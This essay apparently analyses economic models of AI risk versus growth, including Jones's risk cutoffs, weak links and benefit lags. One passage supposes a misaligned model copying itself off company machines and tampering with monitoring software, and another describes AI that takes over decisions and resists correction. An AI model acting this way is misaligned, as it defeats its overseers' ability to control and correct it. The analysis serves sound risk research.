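# When AI's dangers arrive before its economic gains: timing, discounting and the case for acceleration

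## The question and the standard model of growth against catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise living standards faster than any earlier technology, but it could also cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. In a small literature on this trade-off, economists assume that AI brings both faster growth and some chance of disaster, place values on income and survival, and calculate how large a chance of disaster the extra growth would justify. The answer bears on the current dispute over whether governments and companies should hurry AI development or hold it back.

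But the danger and the growth need not arrive together. An AI system that can break into a bank's computers or help someone design a virus is dangerous as soon as the wrong person can use it. The same system raises living standards only after firms have reorganised their work around it, hospitals have tested and adopted the treatments it helped to find, and governments have rewritten the rules that stand in the way. That may take decades. How does this gap affect the case for acceleration, meaning the case for developing a given AI capability sooner?

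Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, thinks in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the bottlenecks that slow AI's benefits may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can break a whole chain of production. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this timing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they expect both benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, disputes the importance of the timing, on the grounds that people will keep dying of disease and old age as long as superintelligence is delayed.

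### Hazard, lag and the value of a year of life

A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up hazards over a period gives the cumulative hazard, which is larger than the probability of a catastrophe in that period. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month. Over twelve months, the cumulative hazard is 0.12, but the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The gap widens as the danger grows, so a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the general rule that the probability of surviving to a given date is e raised to minus the area under the graph of hazard against time up to that date.

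State hazard builds up with the time spent at a capability level, while step hazard comes with each advance to a higher level. The distinction goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Asteroids are the standard example of state hazard. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a strike is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. For AI, Gan classifies the danger that a deployed model acts against its developers' intentions as state hazard. The longer the model is in use, the more chances there are for this to happen. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows carries step hazard.

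The effect of changing the pace depends on which kind of hazard dominates. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. A pause prevents new step hazard while it lasts, but existing models remain dangerous. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe, bringing a risky experiment forward by five years does not by itself change the probability that it ends badly. This assumes that the risk of each experiment does not depend on how many are running at once.

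A hazard is front-loaded if most of it falls at or soon after the date a capability first exists. Step hazard is front-loaded almost by definition, but state hazard is only if it declines after that date, for example because defenders patch the software that a new model can attack.

The slow part of realizing AI's gains is diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and countries after it first works. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, distinguish it from three earlier stages: invention produces new methods, such as large language models; innovation turns them into products; and adoption is the decision of one person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which those decisions accumulate, and it can require changes to firms' structure, social norms and law. The benefit lag, L, is the number of years between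 the date a capability exists and the date it raises growth or lowers mortality. In slides for a talk on the same theme as the 2026 essay, Jones (2026) says electricity and computers took about fifty years to change the economy. Part of the reason is what Jones calls weak links: tasks that production cannot do without, so slow progress in them holds back total output however fast everything else improves.

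How much harm a lag does depends on discounting. The effective discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which future welfare loses weight, adjusted for births and ordinary deaths. Births lower r because they add people to the future and so raise its weight, while deaths raise r. At r = 2%, welfare thirty-five years from now counts for about half as much as welfare today.

Two more quantities describe how much people value consumption and being alive. Utility curvature, γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, called logarithmic or log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. At γ = 2 each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 a quarter as much. Nearly everything below depends on γ.

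The value of a year of life measures how much consumption people would give up to stay alive. American regulators value a life at around $10 million. For a forty-year-old with forty years left, that comes to $250,000 a year. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) divides this by annual consumption of about $40,000 per person and gets roughly six, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The ratio is v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c), where u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c, u′(c) is the marginal utility of consumption, and being dead has a utility of zero.

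### When growth and risk happen at once

*The A.I. Dilemma* is the standard model of growth against catastrophe, because most later work builds on it or criticizes it. It circulated as a working paper in 2023 and was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024). Its two models treat time very differently.

In the simple one, a planner who cares about everybody's welfare has a single decision to make, which is how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of running it makes consumption grow at rate g and exposes humanity to an extinction hazard δ. After T years consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that anyone is left to enjoy it is e^(−δT). Jones then removes time from the problem. All of the growth and all of the risk arrive at the moment of choice, and the survivors, if there are any, live at the new level of consumption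 for ever. Expected welfare is

e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where N is the population and ρ is the discount rate. The factor N/ρ converts one person's utility in one year into the utility of everyone over all the years to come. It multiplies what humanity stands to lose and what it stands to gain by exactly the same amount, and so it cancels when the planner looks for the best T. The rule that remains is to keep the AI running as long as

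δ × v(c) ≤ g

One more year brings growth of g and a probability δ of losing lives worth v(c) each. The planner stops when v(c) reaches g/δ. Everything in the model happens at the same time, so timing cannot matter and the planner's discount rate does not affect the stopping point.

Jones takes g to be 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and tries hazards of 1% and 2% a year, which he describes as "completely made up". With a hazard of 1%, g/δ is 10, and the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six. Under log utility the value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so going from six to ten requires consumption to grow 55-fold. That takes forty years of AI-driven growth, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over the period. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since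 1870.

At γ = 2 the value of life rises linearly with consumption. A 57% increase in consumption is enough to bring it to ten, so the planner stops the AI after four and a half years, having accepted a risk of about 4%. At γ = 3 the AI runs for 2.4 years and the risk is about 2%. If the hazard is 2% a year, g/δ falls to 5, which is below the starting value of life of six, and the planner never switches the AI on at any of these values of γ.

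That last result holds only by a narrow margin. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, keeps the $10 million but uses a newer figure for consumption, $56,000 per person. Spread over forty years, that $10 million makes a year of life worth about four and a half years of consumption, not six, and a planner with log utility facing the 2% hazard would then run the AI for about five years. The calibration is also specific to the United States. At γ = 2, someone living on half of average US consumption, which is more than most of the world has, values a year of life at only two and a half years of their own consumption. That is well under the threshold of five, so they would want the growth. Jones likewise argues that poor countries and low-income Americans have more reason to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

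### When the risk falls on the first day

The richer model puts time back in. Consumption now grows year by year, people are born and die, and the planner adds up the discounted utility of everyone alive at each date. Without AI, consumption per person grows at 2% a year. With AI it grows at 10%. The price of adopting AI is a one-time risk: on the day of adoption, with probability δ, every human dies. (The symbol now stands for a single probability, where in the simple model it was a yearly hazard.)

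Adoption is worthwhile if the welfare it brings, multiplied by the chance of surviving to enjoy it, exceeds welfare without AI. The break-even probability is the risk cutoff:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

If AI would make the whole discounted future 5% better, the planner should accept a little under a 5% chance of losing that future.

Jones sets the discount rate net of births, ρ − b, at 1% a year and ordinary mortality at 1% a year, which together give r = 2%. A year of life is again worth six years of consumption at the start. With γ = 2 the sum is short enough to do by hand. If today's consumption is 1, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, which makes today's utility 6 and puts a ceiling at 7 that no amount of consumption can break through. Adding up the discounted years gives

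U = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone lived at the ceiling from now on. The second is the welfare lost before people reach it, which faster growth reduces. U is 350 − 25 = 325 without AI and 350 − 8.3 = 341.7 with it. The ratio 325/341.7 is 0.951, so the cutoff is 4.9%.

The same calculation gives the following cutoffs for other curvatures. These cutoffs include only the gain in consumption, and Jones finds much higher cutoffs if AI also lengthens lives.

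| Utility curvature γ | Ceiling on yearly utility (today = 6) | Cutoff if growth rises to 10% | Cutoff if consumption becomes infinite at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (near log) | 106 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The differences between the rows are much larger than the uncertainty about growth. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites in the 2025 paper, found a median estimate of existential risk of 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. A planner with near-log utility would readily accept either risk. One with γ = 2 would find 5% slightly too high, and one with γ = 3 would find both far too high. The three planners disagree about how much better life gets when a rich country becomes several times richer, not about AI.

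### Why infinite consumption buys so little

The last column of the table covers what economists call a singularity, in which AI drives consumption to infinity on the day of adoption. At γ = 2, a singularity raises the cutoff only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

The ceiling explains this. An average American today already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so the most that consumption can ever add is one-seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth of 2% a year is on its way to closing that gap anyway, and at r = 2% it closes half of it, in discounted terms, without any help from AI. A singularity therefore delivers the other half. Half of one-seventh is one-fourteenth, which is 7.1%. Jones's general formula, for the case in which mortality does not change, has these same two parts:

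δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

where v is the value of a year of life today and g₀ is growth without AI. The more people already value their lives, and the faster the economy would grow without AI, the less risk the planner will run.

When γ is 1 or below, utility has no ceiling. Infinite consumption then means infinite utility, so the planner should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1, as much of the economics literature does. His reason is a judgement about which conclusions are tolerable, not a measurement of anyone's preferences. The measured input is the value of life, which every row of the table fits equally well.

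When growth of 10% a year already takes people most of the way to the ceiling, infinite growth is not much better than very fast growth. Jones put this more strongly in an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, calling 10% growth "just as good as a singularity". At γ = 2, however, the cutoffs imply that 10% growth is worth about two-thirds as much as a singularity.

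### What the richer model assumes about time

Unlike in the simple model, the discount rate now affects the answer. Heavier discounting reduces the value of the future that extinction would destroy, which makes the planner willing to take more risk. But it also reduces the value of growth, because the gains build up over years while the risk comes at the start. For γ = 2, the formula gives a cutoff that rises from 3.5% at r = 1% to 4.9% at 2% and 5.7% at 4%, then falls to 5.1% at 10%. In the singularity case the gains are immediate, so only the first effect operates and the cutoff rises steadily with r. The cutoff in that case falls to zero as r does, so a planner who gives all future generations full weight would take no risk for the sake of consumption alone.

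Other assumptions also affect the cutoffs. The model assumes that without AI, humanity faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to treating stagnation as perfectly safe, since dangerous technologies already exist and further progress may help to contain them. If they are right, the true cutoff is higher than the table shows. But the planner also regards a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones accepts that their view could lead to more conservative cutoffs.

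The model also considers only two options, adopting AI now or never adopting it. A risk below δ* means that adopting now is better than never adopting, but not necessarily better than adopting in ten years, when safety research might have reduced the risk. Jones says that waiting for such progress may be the best course. The 35% and 4.9% figures therefore cannot be used to show that acceleration is better than waiting.

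The richer model places the entire risk on the first day, so discounting does not reduce it. The gains take longer, since consumption growing at 10% a year needs about seven years to double. At γ = 2, the AI path's yearly advantage over the ordinary path peaks about twenty years after adoption, then shrinks as the ordinary path catches up towards the same ceiling. But the benefit lag is zero, because growth jumps from 2% to 10% on the day AI arrives, with no period in which firms are still working out how to use it.

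## The case that danger comes before the gains

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones drops the assumption that growth jumps on the day AI arrives, and expects weak links to hold back the large gains, perhaps for decades. The abstract of the January 2026 working paper did not mention that weak links might also speed up the risks, but Jones has since made this one of the essay's three main points. The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published the essay in summer 2026. Jones finished it before Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, approached him about a job. He has been on leave from Stanford and on Anthropic's payroll since 30 June 2026, according to 冷眸 (2026) in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of the essay.

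### Why free software would add only 2%

A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Economists express this with a production function whose elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one. The elasticity measures how readily producers can use more of one task to make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, build their growth model on many such tasks, but two groups are enough to show how it works:

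Y = [s·A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s)·B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, A is the output of the tasks that AI takes over, B is the output of all the other tasks, and s is the share of today's costs that goes on A. Today Y, A and B all equal 1. At σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (s/A + (1 − s)/B)

As A grows without limit, s/A approaches zero and Y approaches 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output to 1/0.98, about 2% above today's level. With an elasticity of one or more, infinite software would mean infinite output.

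Jones also considers what would happen if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be 50% of the economy's inputs. GDP would rise by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor. That is a small return on automating half of the economy, and it depends heavily on σ. For any elasticity below one, the limit on output is

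(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This formula gives 19% only if σ is about 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes to Jones and Tonetti's model. If σ is 0.5, the baseline in slides that Jones and Tonetti presented in January 2026, the same automation would double output.

| Share of today's costs that becomes free and unlimited | Output at σ = 0.2 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
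|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% higher | 2% higher |
| 50% (all cognitive labour) | 19% higher | 2 times today's |
| 85% (17 links out of 20) | 61% higher | 6.7 times today's |
| 99% | 3.2 times today's | 100 times today's |

The formula also holds B fixed. If all displaced cognitive workers moved into the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, B would double and the 19% gain would become 138%. That would take retraining on an enormous scale, so the 19% is better read as the gain before the workforce adjusts than as a ceiling. New inventions would also raise B. Jones and Tonetti's simulations include that feedback, and the acceleration is still spread over decades.

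Some evidence that σ is below one comes from computers. *AI and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) reports that the share of GDP paid to computers fell from about 3% to 2% over 25 years, even as they became vastly cheaper and spread everywhere. If businesses could easily swap computing for other inputs, they would have spent a growing share on it as the price dropped. But a falling share fits any elasticity below one, so it does not help to choose between 0.2 and 0.5.

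### Breaking one link

Large gains require nearly every link in the economy to improve, but one broken link may be enough to cause harm. Jones's usual examples are the rubber seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the supply chains that failed during Covid-19. He argues that an AI with superhuman software engineering skills could let a bad actor hack the financial system or a virology lab. Making software free would make the country about 2% richer, but the same skill at writing code might be enough for such an attack.

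By the same formula, if an attack wiped out 90% of software's output and left everything else intact, total output would fall by 15% at σ = 0.5 and by 73% at σ = 0.2. A low elasticity therefore makes the gains from AI smaller and the damage from sabotage larger.

The elasticity also depends on how long people have had to adjust. A firm that loses a supplier can usually find another or redesign the product within a year, but not by the next morning. So the elasticity is lowest just after a sudden attack, when the damage occurs. Much of the damage is also temporary, because people eventually repair what broke.

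The weak-link formula covers the harm from a banking collapse, which would come mainly through lost production. It does not cover the main danger from a virology lab, because an escaped pathogen would kill people whether or not the lab mattered to the economy. The formula therefore gives good support for early disruption, but it does not establish early extinction. For a catastrophe on that scale, Jones's argument has to rest on how easily AI could help someone make or release a pathogen.

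In the San Francisco talk, Jones imagines a future chatbot, available to anyone for $20 a month, that can design a virus far deadlier than Covid whose symptoms take three weeks to appear. He says nuclear weapons were manageable because there were essentially two groups to watch, and asks what would happen if 8 billion people each had a red button. Even if each person had only an independent one-in-ten-billion chance of pressing it in a given year, the chance that somebody would press it that year would be about 55%. But an attacker with a design for a virus would still have to make it and spread it, and those steps may be weak links too.

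### Danger before the first customer

The other kind of catastrophe Jones describes could happen without a bad actor. He compares advanced AI to a spaceship seen near Pluto on its way to Earth, because in both cases an intelligence is arriving whose goals nobody knows. He repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question of how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. Jones regards this risk as more speculative than misuse.

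If the risk is real, it could arise before the public can misuse the model. A company that has finished training a model usually tests it before selling it, and may also use it to work on the company's own code and research. This gives the model access to some of the company's computers. If its goals differed from those of its developers and it were capable enough, it could copy itself to machines outside the company or tamper with the software that engineers use to monitor it. At that point the model would have no customers and would have added almost nothing to GDP.

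The danger from a model running inside the company is step hazard, which arises however few people use the model. Any months the model spends there before release also count towards the benefit lag, even though the public has not yet heard of it. Postponing the release would reduce misuse by outsiders, but would not remove the danger from a model already running on the company's own computers.

### Would a boom come first?

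Well before Jones's essay, AI safety researchers were arguing about whether danger or growth would come first, as part of a debate about "takeoff", the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) expected growth to come first. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubled within a single year (100% growth).

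The argument is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI first. That weaker system would already transform the economy, and its military capabilities would be almost as great as those of the stronger one. Christiano thought merely very powerful AI might produce growth of 50% a year, and that incredibly powerful AI would follow some years later, not months or decades. World output would then indicate how close the most dangerous systems were, and people would live through an extraordinary boom before those systems arrived. Christiano was far from certain of this, giving a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

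In 2020, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued against using GDP to define either the speed of AI takeoff or the arrival of transformative AI. He argued that the date that matters to anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe is the point of no return, after which they can no longer do much about it. That point could fall well before or well after growth accelerates, and Kokotajlo thought it would probably fall before. One definition he criticised, from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, covers software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The definition doesn't require people to actually use the software that widely, so software could meet it years before a change in growth appeared in the statistics.

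Another early reply to Christiano anticipated the weak-link argument. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in a typical shopping basket ten times cheaper and leaves other prices unchanged. The basket now costs 55% of what it did, so a shopper with the same income can buy 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI instead makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs just over 50% of the original price, and the shopper can buy 2.0 times as many. The second AI is far more capable and its dangers might be very different, but it would raise GDP only a little more than the first.

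Christiano could be right that capabilities improve gradually and still be wrong that a visible economic boom will give warning of more dangerous AI. The boom comes first only if people put a slightly weaker AI to use before its successor arrives. If the successor takes three years and the benefit lag, L, is ten, the more dangerous system exists seven years before the weaker one shows up in the growth figures. If L is one year, the boom comes first, as he expected. The disagreement is therefore partly about L.

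Later researchers found ways to measure takeoff without GDP. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. This measure depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. If they are right, ordinary growth figures during that period will be poor evidence that AI is still safe, though they won't be evidence that a catastrophe is near either.

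### What to do with the interval

In slides for a May 2026 talk at Stanford, Jones recommends using the years before the gains arrive to prepare, and does not conclude that anyone should stop AI. He would have the United States spend about $100 billion a year on safety, roughly a third of 1% of its GDP.

Jones wants to slow AI development down. In San Francisco he proposed taxing the chips that companies use to train AI and spending the revenue on safety research. He said a 10% tax would probably achieve nothing, given how much companies already pay for the chips, and suggested a tax of ten times the price. His reason is that the laboratories are in a race. Their leaders may all worry about safety, but each reasons that stopping alone would accomplish little because the others would carry on. Jones thinks they would agree to slow down together if they could verify that everyone else was doing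 so. He expects that China could join such an agreement too, with outside inspectors checking the tax, because China does not want a catastrophe either. He accepts that cures for diseases such as cancer would come later as a result.

Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, suggests more hopefully that the slow arrival of the gains may allow time to work on existential risk. Slow diffusion does allow time to address harms that grow with AI's role in the economy, such as mass unemployment or an irreversible dependence on AI managers, but not dangers that come early, such as a model that can already help someone design a virus. People would be exposed to that danger throughout the years between the capability and the gains, so preparation has to happen before the capability exists or consist of restricting who can use it. The chip tax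 would give more time for early preparation by delaying the capability. The safety budget would help only if the research produced something usable before the dangerous model was finished, or soon enough afterwards to shorten the exposure.

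## How a delay in the gains changes the acceptable risk

Jones's richer model has no benefit lag, but one can be added by delaying the faster growth. Humanity still faces a one-time risk of extinction on the first day. If it survives, consumption keeps growing at the ordinary 2% a year until year L, then grows at 10% a year. Jones has not published this case, so the figures below are original calculations from the equations in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

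### Adding the lag

For anyone who survives the first day, life with AI and life without it are identical until year L. After that, the comparison is the same as in the original model, except that it starts L years later and people are already richer.

Take γ = 2 and set today's consumption to 1. Utility then falls short of its ceiling of 7 by 1/c, and AI can only help by closing that shortfall sooner. By year L, ordinary growth has multiplied consumption by e^(0.02L) and divided the shortfall by the same amount, so AI has less left to add. Discounting at r = 2% divides the gain by e^(0.02L) a second time. With no lag the gain was 341.67 − 325 = 16.67. With a lag it is

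gain = 16.67 × e^(−0.04L)

Extinction on the first day still costs the whole future, which is worth 325 plus the gain. The risk cutoff is the share of that total which AI contributes:

δ* = gain / (325 + gain)

A lag of twenty years cuts the gain from 16.67 to 7.49, and the cutoff becomes 7.49/332.49, or 2.3%. For other curvatures the starting numbers differ, but the gain always shrinks by the factor

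e^(−[r + (γ − 1)g₀]L)

where g₀ is growth without AI. The resulting cutoffs, which again count only consumption, are as follows.

| Utility curvature γ | No lag | 10-year lag | 20-year lag | 40-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 36% | 32% | 28% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 7.8% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

A planner with log utility tolerates a high risk of extinction even when the gains are delayed. If the gains take forty years to arrive, the planner will still accept a one-in-five chance. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% and 10%. The planner would refuse a 10% risk only if the lag reached about 82 years, and a 5% risk only if it reached about 119 years.

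At γ = 2 and above, the planner already rejects both risks without a lag, and the lag lowers the acceptable risk further. With a twenty-year lag and γ = 2, a 5% risk is more than double the highest risk the planner would accept.

The lag can change the decision for curvatures in between. One such value is γ = 1.5, which is roughly what people's measured behaviour implies, according to harsimony's LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024). At this value, a planner would just accept a 10% risk if growth took off at once, but would refuse it if growth took off a year later. The same planner would accept a 5% risk for any lag up to about 26 years, so whether AI takes ten years or forty to transform the economy could decide whether the gamble is worth taking.

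### Why later gains are worth less

The exponent in the shrinking factor has two parts. The first, r, is ordinary discounting. The second, (γ − 1)g₀, accounts for people being richer when the gains come. After twenty years of 2% growth, consumption is 49% higher than today. If γ = 2, doubling consumption at that point adds only 67% as much welfare as doubling it now. Under log utility, where γ = 1, the second part is zero.

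Together the two parts halve the gain for every 35 years of delay under log utility, every 17 years at γ = 2 and every 12 years at γ = 3. When curvature is high, a delay can matter more than the size of the boom. At γ = 2, a singularity that arrives in ten years is worth about as much as 10% growth that starts today.

The second part also depends on how well the economy does without AI. Ageing populations and diminishing returns to research could pull growth below the 2% that Jones assumes. If ordinary growth were 1%, people would be poorer when AI's gains arrived, and the gains would matter more to them. With γ = 2 and a twenty-year lag, the cutoff would rise from 2.3% to 4.2%. Someone who expects stagnation therefore has a stronger case for accepting risk.

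Poorer countries have more reason than rich ones to accept the risks of AI only if its benefits reach them reasonably soon. At γ = 2, someone living on half of average American consumption would accept a 10% risk for immediate growth, about twice as much as the average American would. If the gains took forty years to reach them, they would accept 2.2%, about the same as the average American facing a twenty-year lag.

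### How much of the fall comes from the gap

The cutoff is lower at L = 20 partly because people will be richer in twenty years, which would lower it even if the danger and the gains arrived together. To separate this effect from that of the gap between danger and gains, suppose that the extinction risk also comes in year 20, on the day that faster growth begins.

At γ = 2, the future without AI, measured from year 20, is then worth 350 − 25/1.49 = 333.2. The future with AI is worth 350 − 8.33/1.49 = 344.4. The ratio of the two values gives a cutoff of 3.2% for acceptable risk, compared with 2.3% when only the gains are delayed.

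| Utility curvature γ | Risk and gains both now | Both in 20 years | Risk now, gains in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 8.3% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

At γ = 2, the cutoff falls by 2.6 percentage points in all. Of those, 1.6 come from people being richer by the time AI arrives, and the rest come from the danger arriving before the gains. In proportional terms the two effects are nearly equal, since each step lowers the remaining cutoff by about a third. At γ = 3, greater wealth accounts for most of the fall in both percentage points and proportional terms. Under log utility, nearly all of the fall comes from the gap between the danger and the gains.

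This limits the effect of the timing argument. It changes the cutoff most, in percentage points, for people with log utility, who would accept a large risk anyway, and least for people with high curvature, who would reject all but the smallest risks anyway.

For a danger at any date, the cutoff is the discounted gain from AI divided by the discounted value of whatever future remains when the danger arrives. If γ = 2 and the gains start in year 20, the planner would accept a 2.3% risk if the danger came today, 2.7% if it came in year 10, 3.2% in year 20 and 4.8% in year 40. A danger that arrives well after the boom is easier to accept because people will have had some good years first and because discounting reduces the loss. If Christiano is right that the boom comes before the most dangerous systems, the figure for year 40 is the better guide.

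### Impatience stops favouring the gamble

People who care little about the distant future have more reason to risk it for growth if the singularity is immediate, but not if consumption becomes infinite only after twenty years. The cutoffs below are for γ = 2.

| Effective discount rate r | Cutoff with no lag | Cutoff with a 20-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 10.2% | 2.7% |
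| 10% | 11.9% | 1.2% |

With the lag, the cutoff peaks at a discount rate of about 2.5% and then falls. A longer lag moves the peak to a lower discount rate, about 1.5% when the lag is forty years.

Heavier discounting can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether it shrinks the loss from extinction or the gain from AI faster. If a singularity happens immediately, its benefit is greatest on the first day and then fades, because ordinary growth would have brought people closer to the utility ceiling anyway. The loss from extinction does not fade in this way, because extinction takes away at least 6 units of utility in every future year. A planner who discounts heavily therefore counts most of the benefit but only part of the loss, and accepts more risk.

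With a twenty-year lag, AI adds nothing to the next twenty years, but extinction would still take them away. Those years carry 63% of the weight of the entire future at r = 5%, compared with 18% at r = 1%. An impatient planner who accepts the gamble is therefore risking most of what they value for gains that they discount heavily.

When growth rises to 10% instead of becoming infinite, the cutoff for acceptable risk peaks at a discount rate of about 5% even without a lag, and a twenty-year lag moves the peak to a discount rate of about 2%. Under log utility there is no peak. The gap between the two growth paths keeps widening forever and adds more welfare every year, so most of the gain lies far in the future. Heavier discounting therefore lowers the cutoff even without a lag, from 50% at r = 1% to 20% at r = 5%.

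As a result, how patient someone is doesn't by itself determine whether they favor acceleration. If γ is above 1, someone who cares mainly about the next twenty years and someone who gives all generations equal weight would both take very little risk for gains that come later.

### Where another model puts the danger

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reverse the order of events in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, the gains start at once, and the danger may come at the same time or much later. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or permanently disempowers it. Growiec lists the paper as published in *Economic Modelling*.

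The model concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. For it to end in doom, several things must happen. The AI must be developed (probability p₁) and take over the main decisions in the economy and government (p₂). It must then either have goals that conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), or start out with good goals and go wrong later without letting anyone correct it (p₄). An AI that does accept correction is called corrigible. Put together,

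p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The first term is the immediate danger and the second is the delayed one. If p₃ and p₄ are each 10%, the chance of doom after a takeover is 19%, and a little under half of that comes from the delayed danger.

Growiec and Prettner describe several ways the delayed danger could arise. An AI might pursue a definition of human consumption that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water or breathable air. The omission would do no harm until someone invented a way to produce everything else without the missing item. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up unnoticed, such as pollution or the loss of human purpose. Or the AI might stop working after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it.

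Consumption grows at 1.75% a year until a takeover, which immediately raises growth to between 5% and 40%. The baseline is 30%, the top of the range that Growiec and Prettner give for the historical growth of computing hardware. The reason for tying the boom to a takeover resembles Jones's weak links argument. If people kept making the important decisions, their slowness would hold back an otherwise automated economy, so explosive growth requires them to give up control.

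With a discount rate of 3%, a planner choosing between this AI and ordinary growth would accept the following.

| | Log utility | γ = 1.5 (baseline) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable chance of extinction on the day of takeover | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |
| Earliest acceptable date if extinction is certain | 42 years after takeover | 196 years | 379 years |

If the danger comes fifty years after the takeover, the baseline planner accepts a 1.2% chance of it, along with a 0.003% chance of extinction on the first day. The 1.2% is over four times the 0.28% that the planner accepts when all the danger is immediate. Almost all of the difference comes from discounting the later danger at 3% a year for fifty years.

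In another scenario the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption for as long as the economy grows, which makes extinction certain in the end. Growiec and Prettner's equations imply that the baseline planner would accept such a hazard if it started at about 0.004% a year, because a hazard that small leaves almost the whole gain intact. They report that the planner would never accept it, which is slightly too strong.

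They also calculate that, with log utility, the planner who accepts a 45% chance of extinction would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10% chance. The two results are consistent because, if consumption grows at 30% a year, losing 87.5% of it sets people back by only about seven years. The same sacrifice would be much harder to bear during a twenty-year lag, because people would live on an eighth of what they would otherwise consume, with no boom to make up for it.

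The cutoffs at γ = 1.5 and γ = 2 are very low mainly because of how highly the model values life, and timing has little to do with it. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of death equal to that of living at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 years at γ = 2. If a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, which is Jones's figure, and the rest of the baseline is unchanged, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to 16%.

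A delay lowers the acceptable risk by nearly the same proportion under both calibrations. If growth took off twenty years after the takeover, the cutoff would fall from 0.28% to 0.13% under the paper's calibration, and from 16% to 8% if a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

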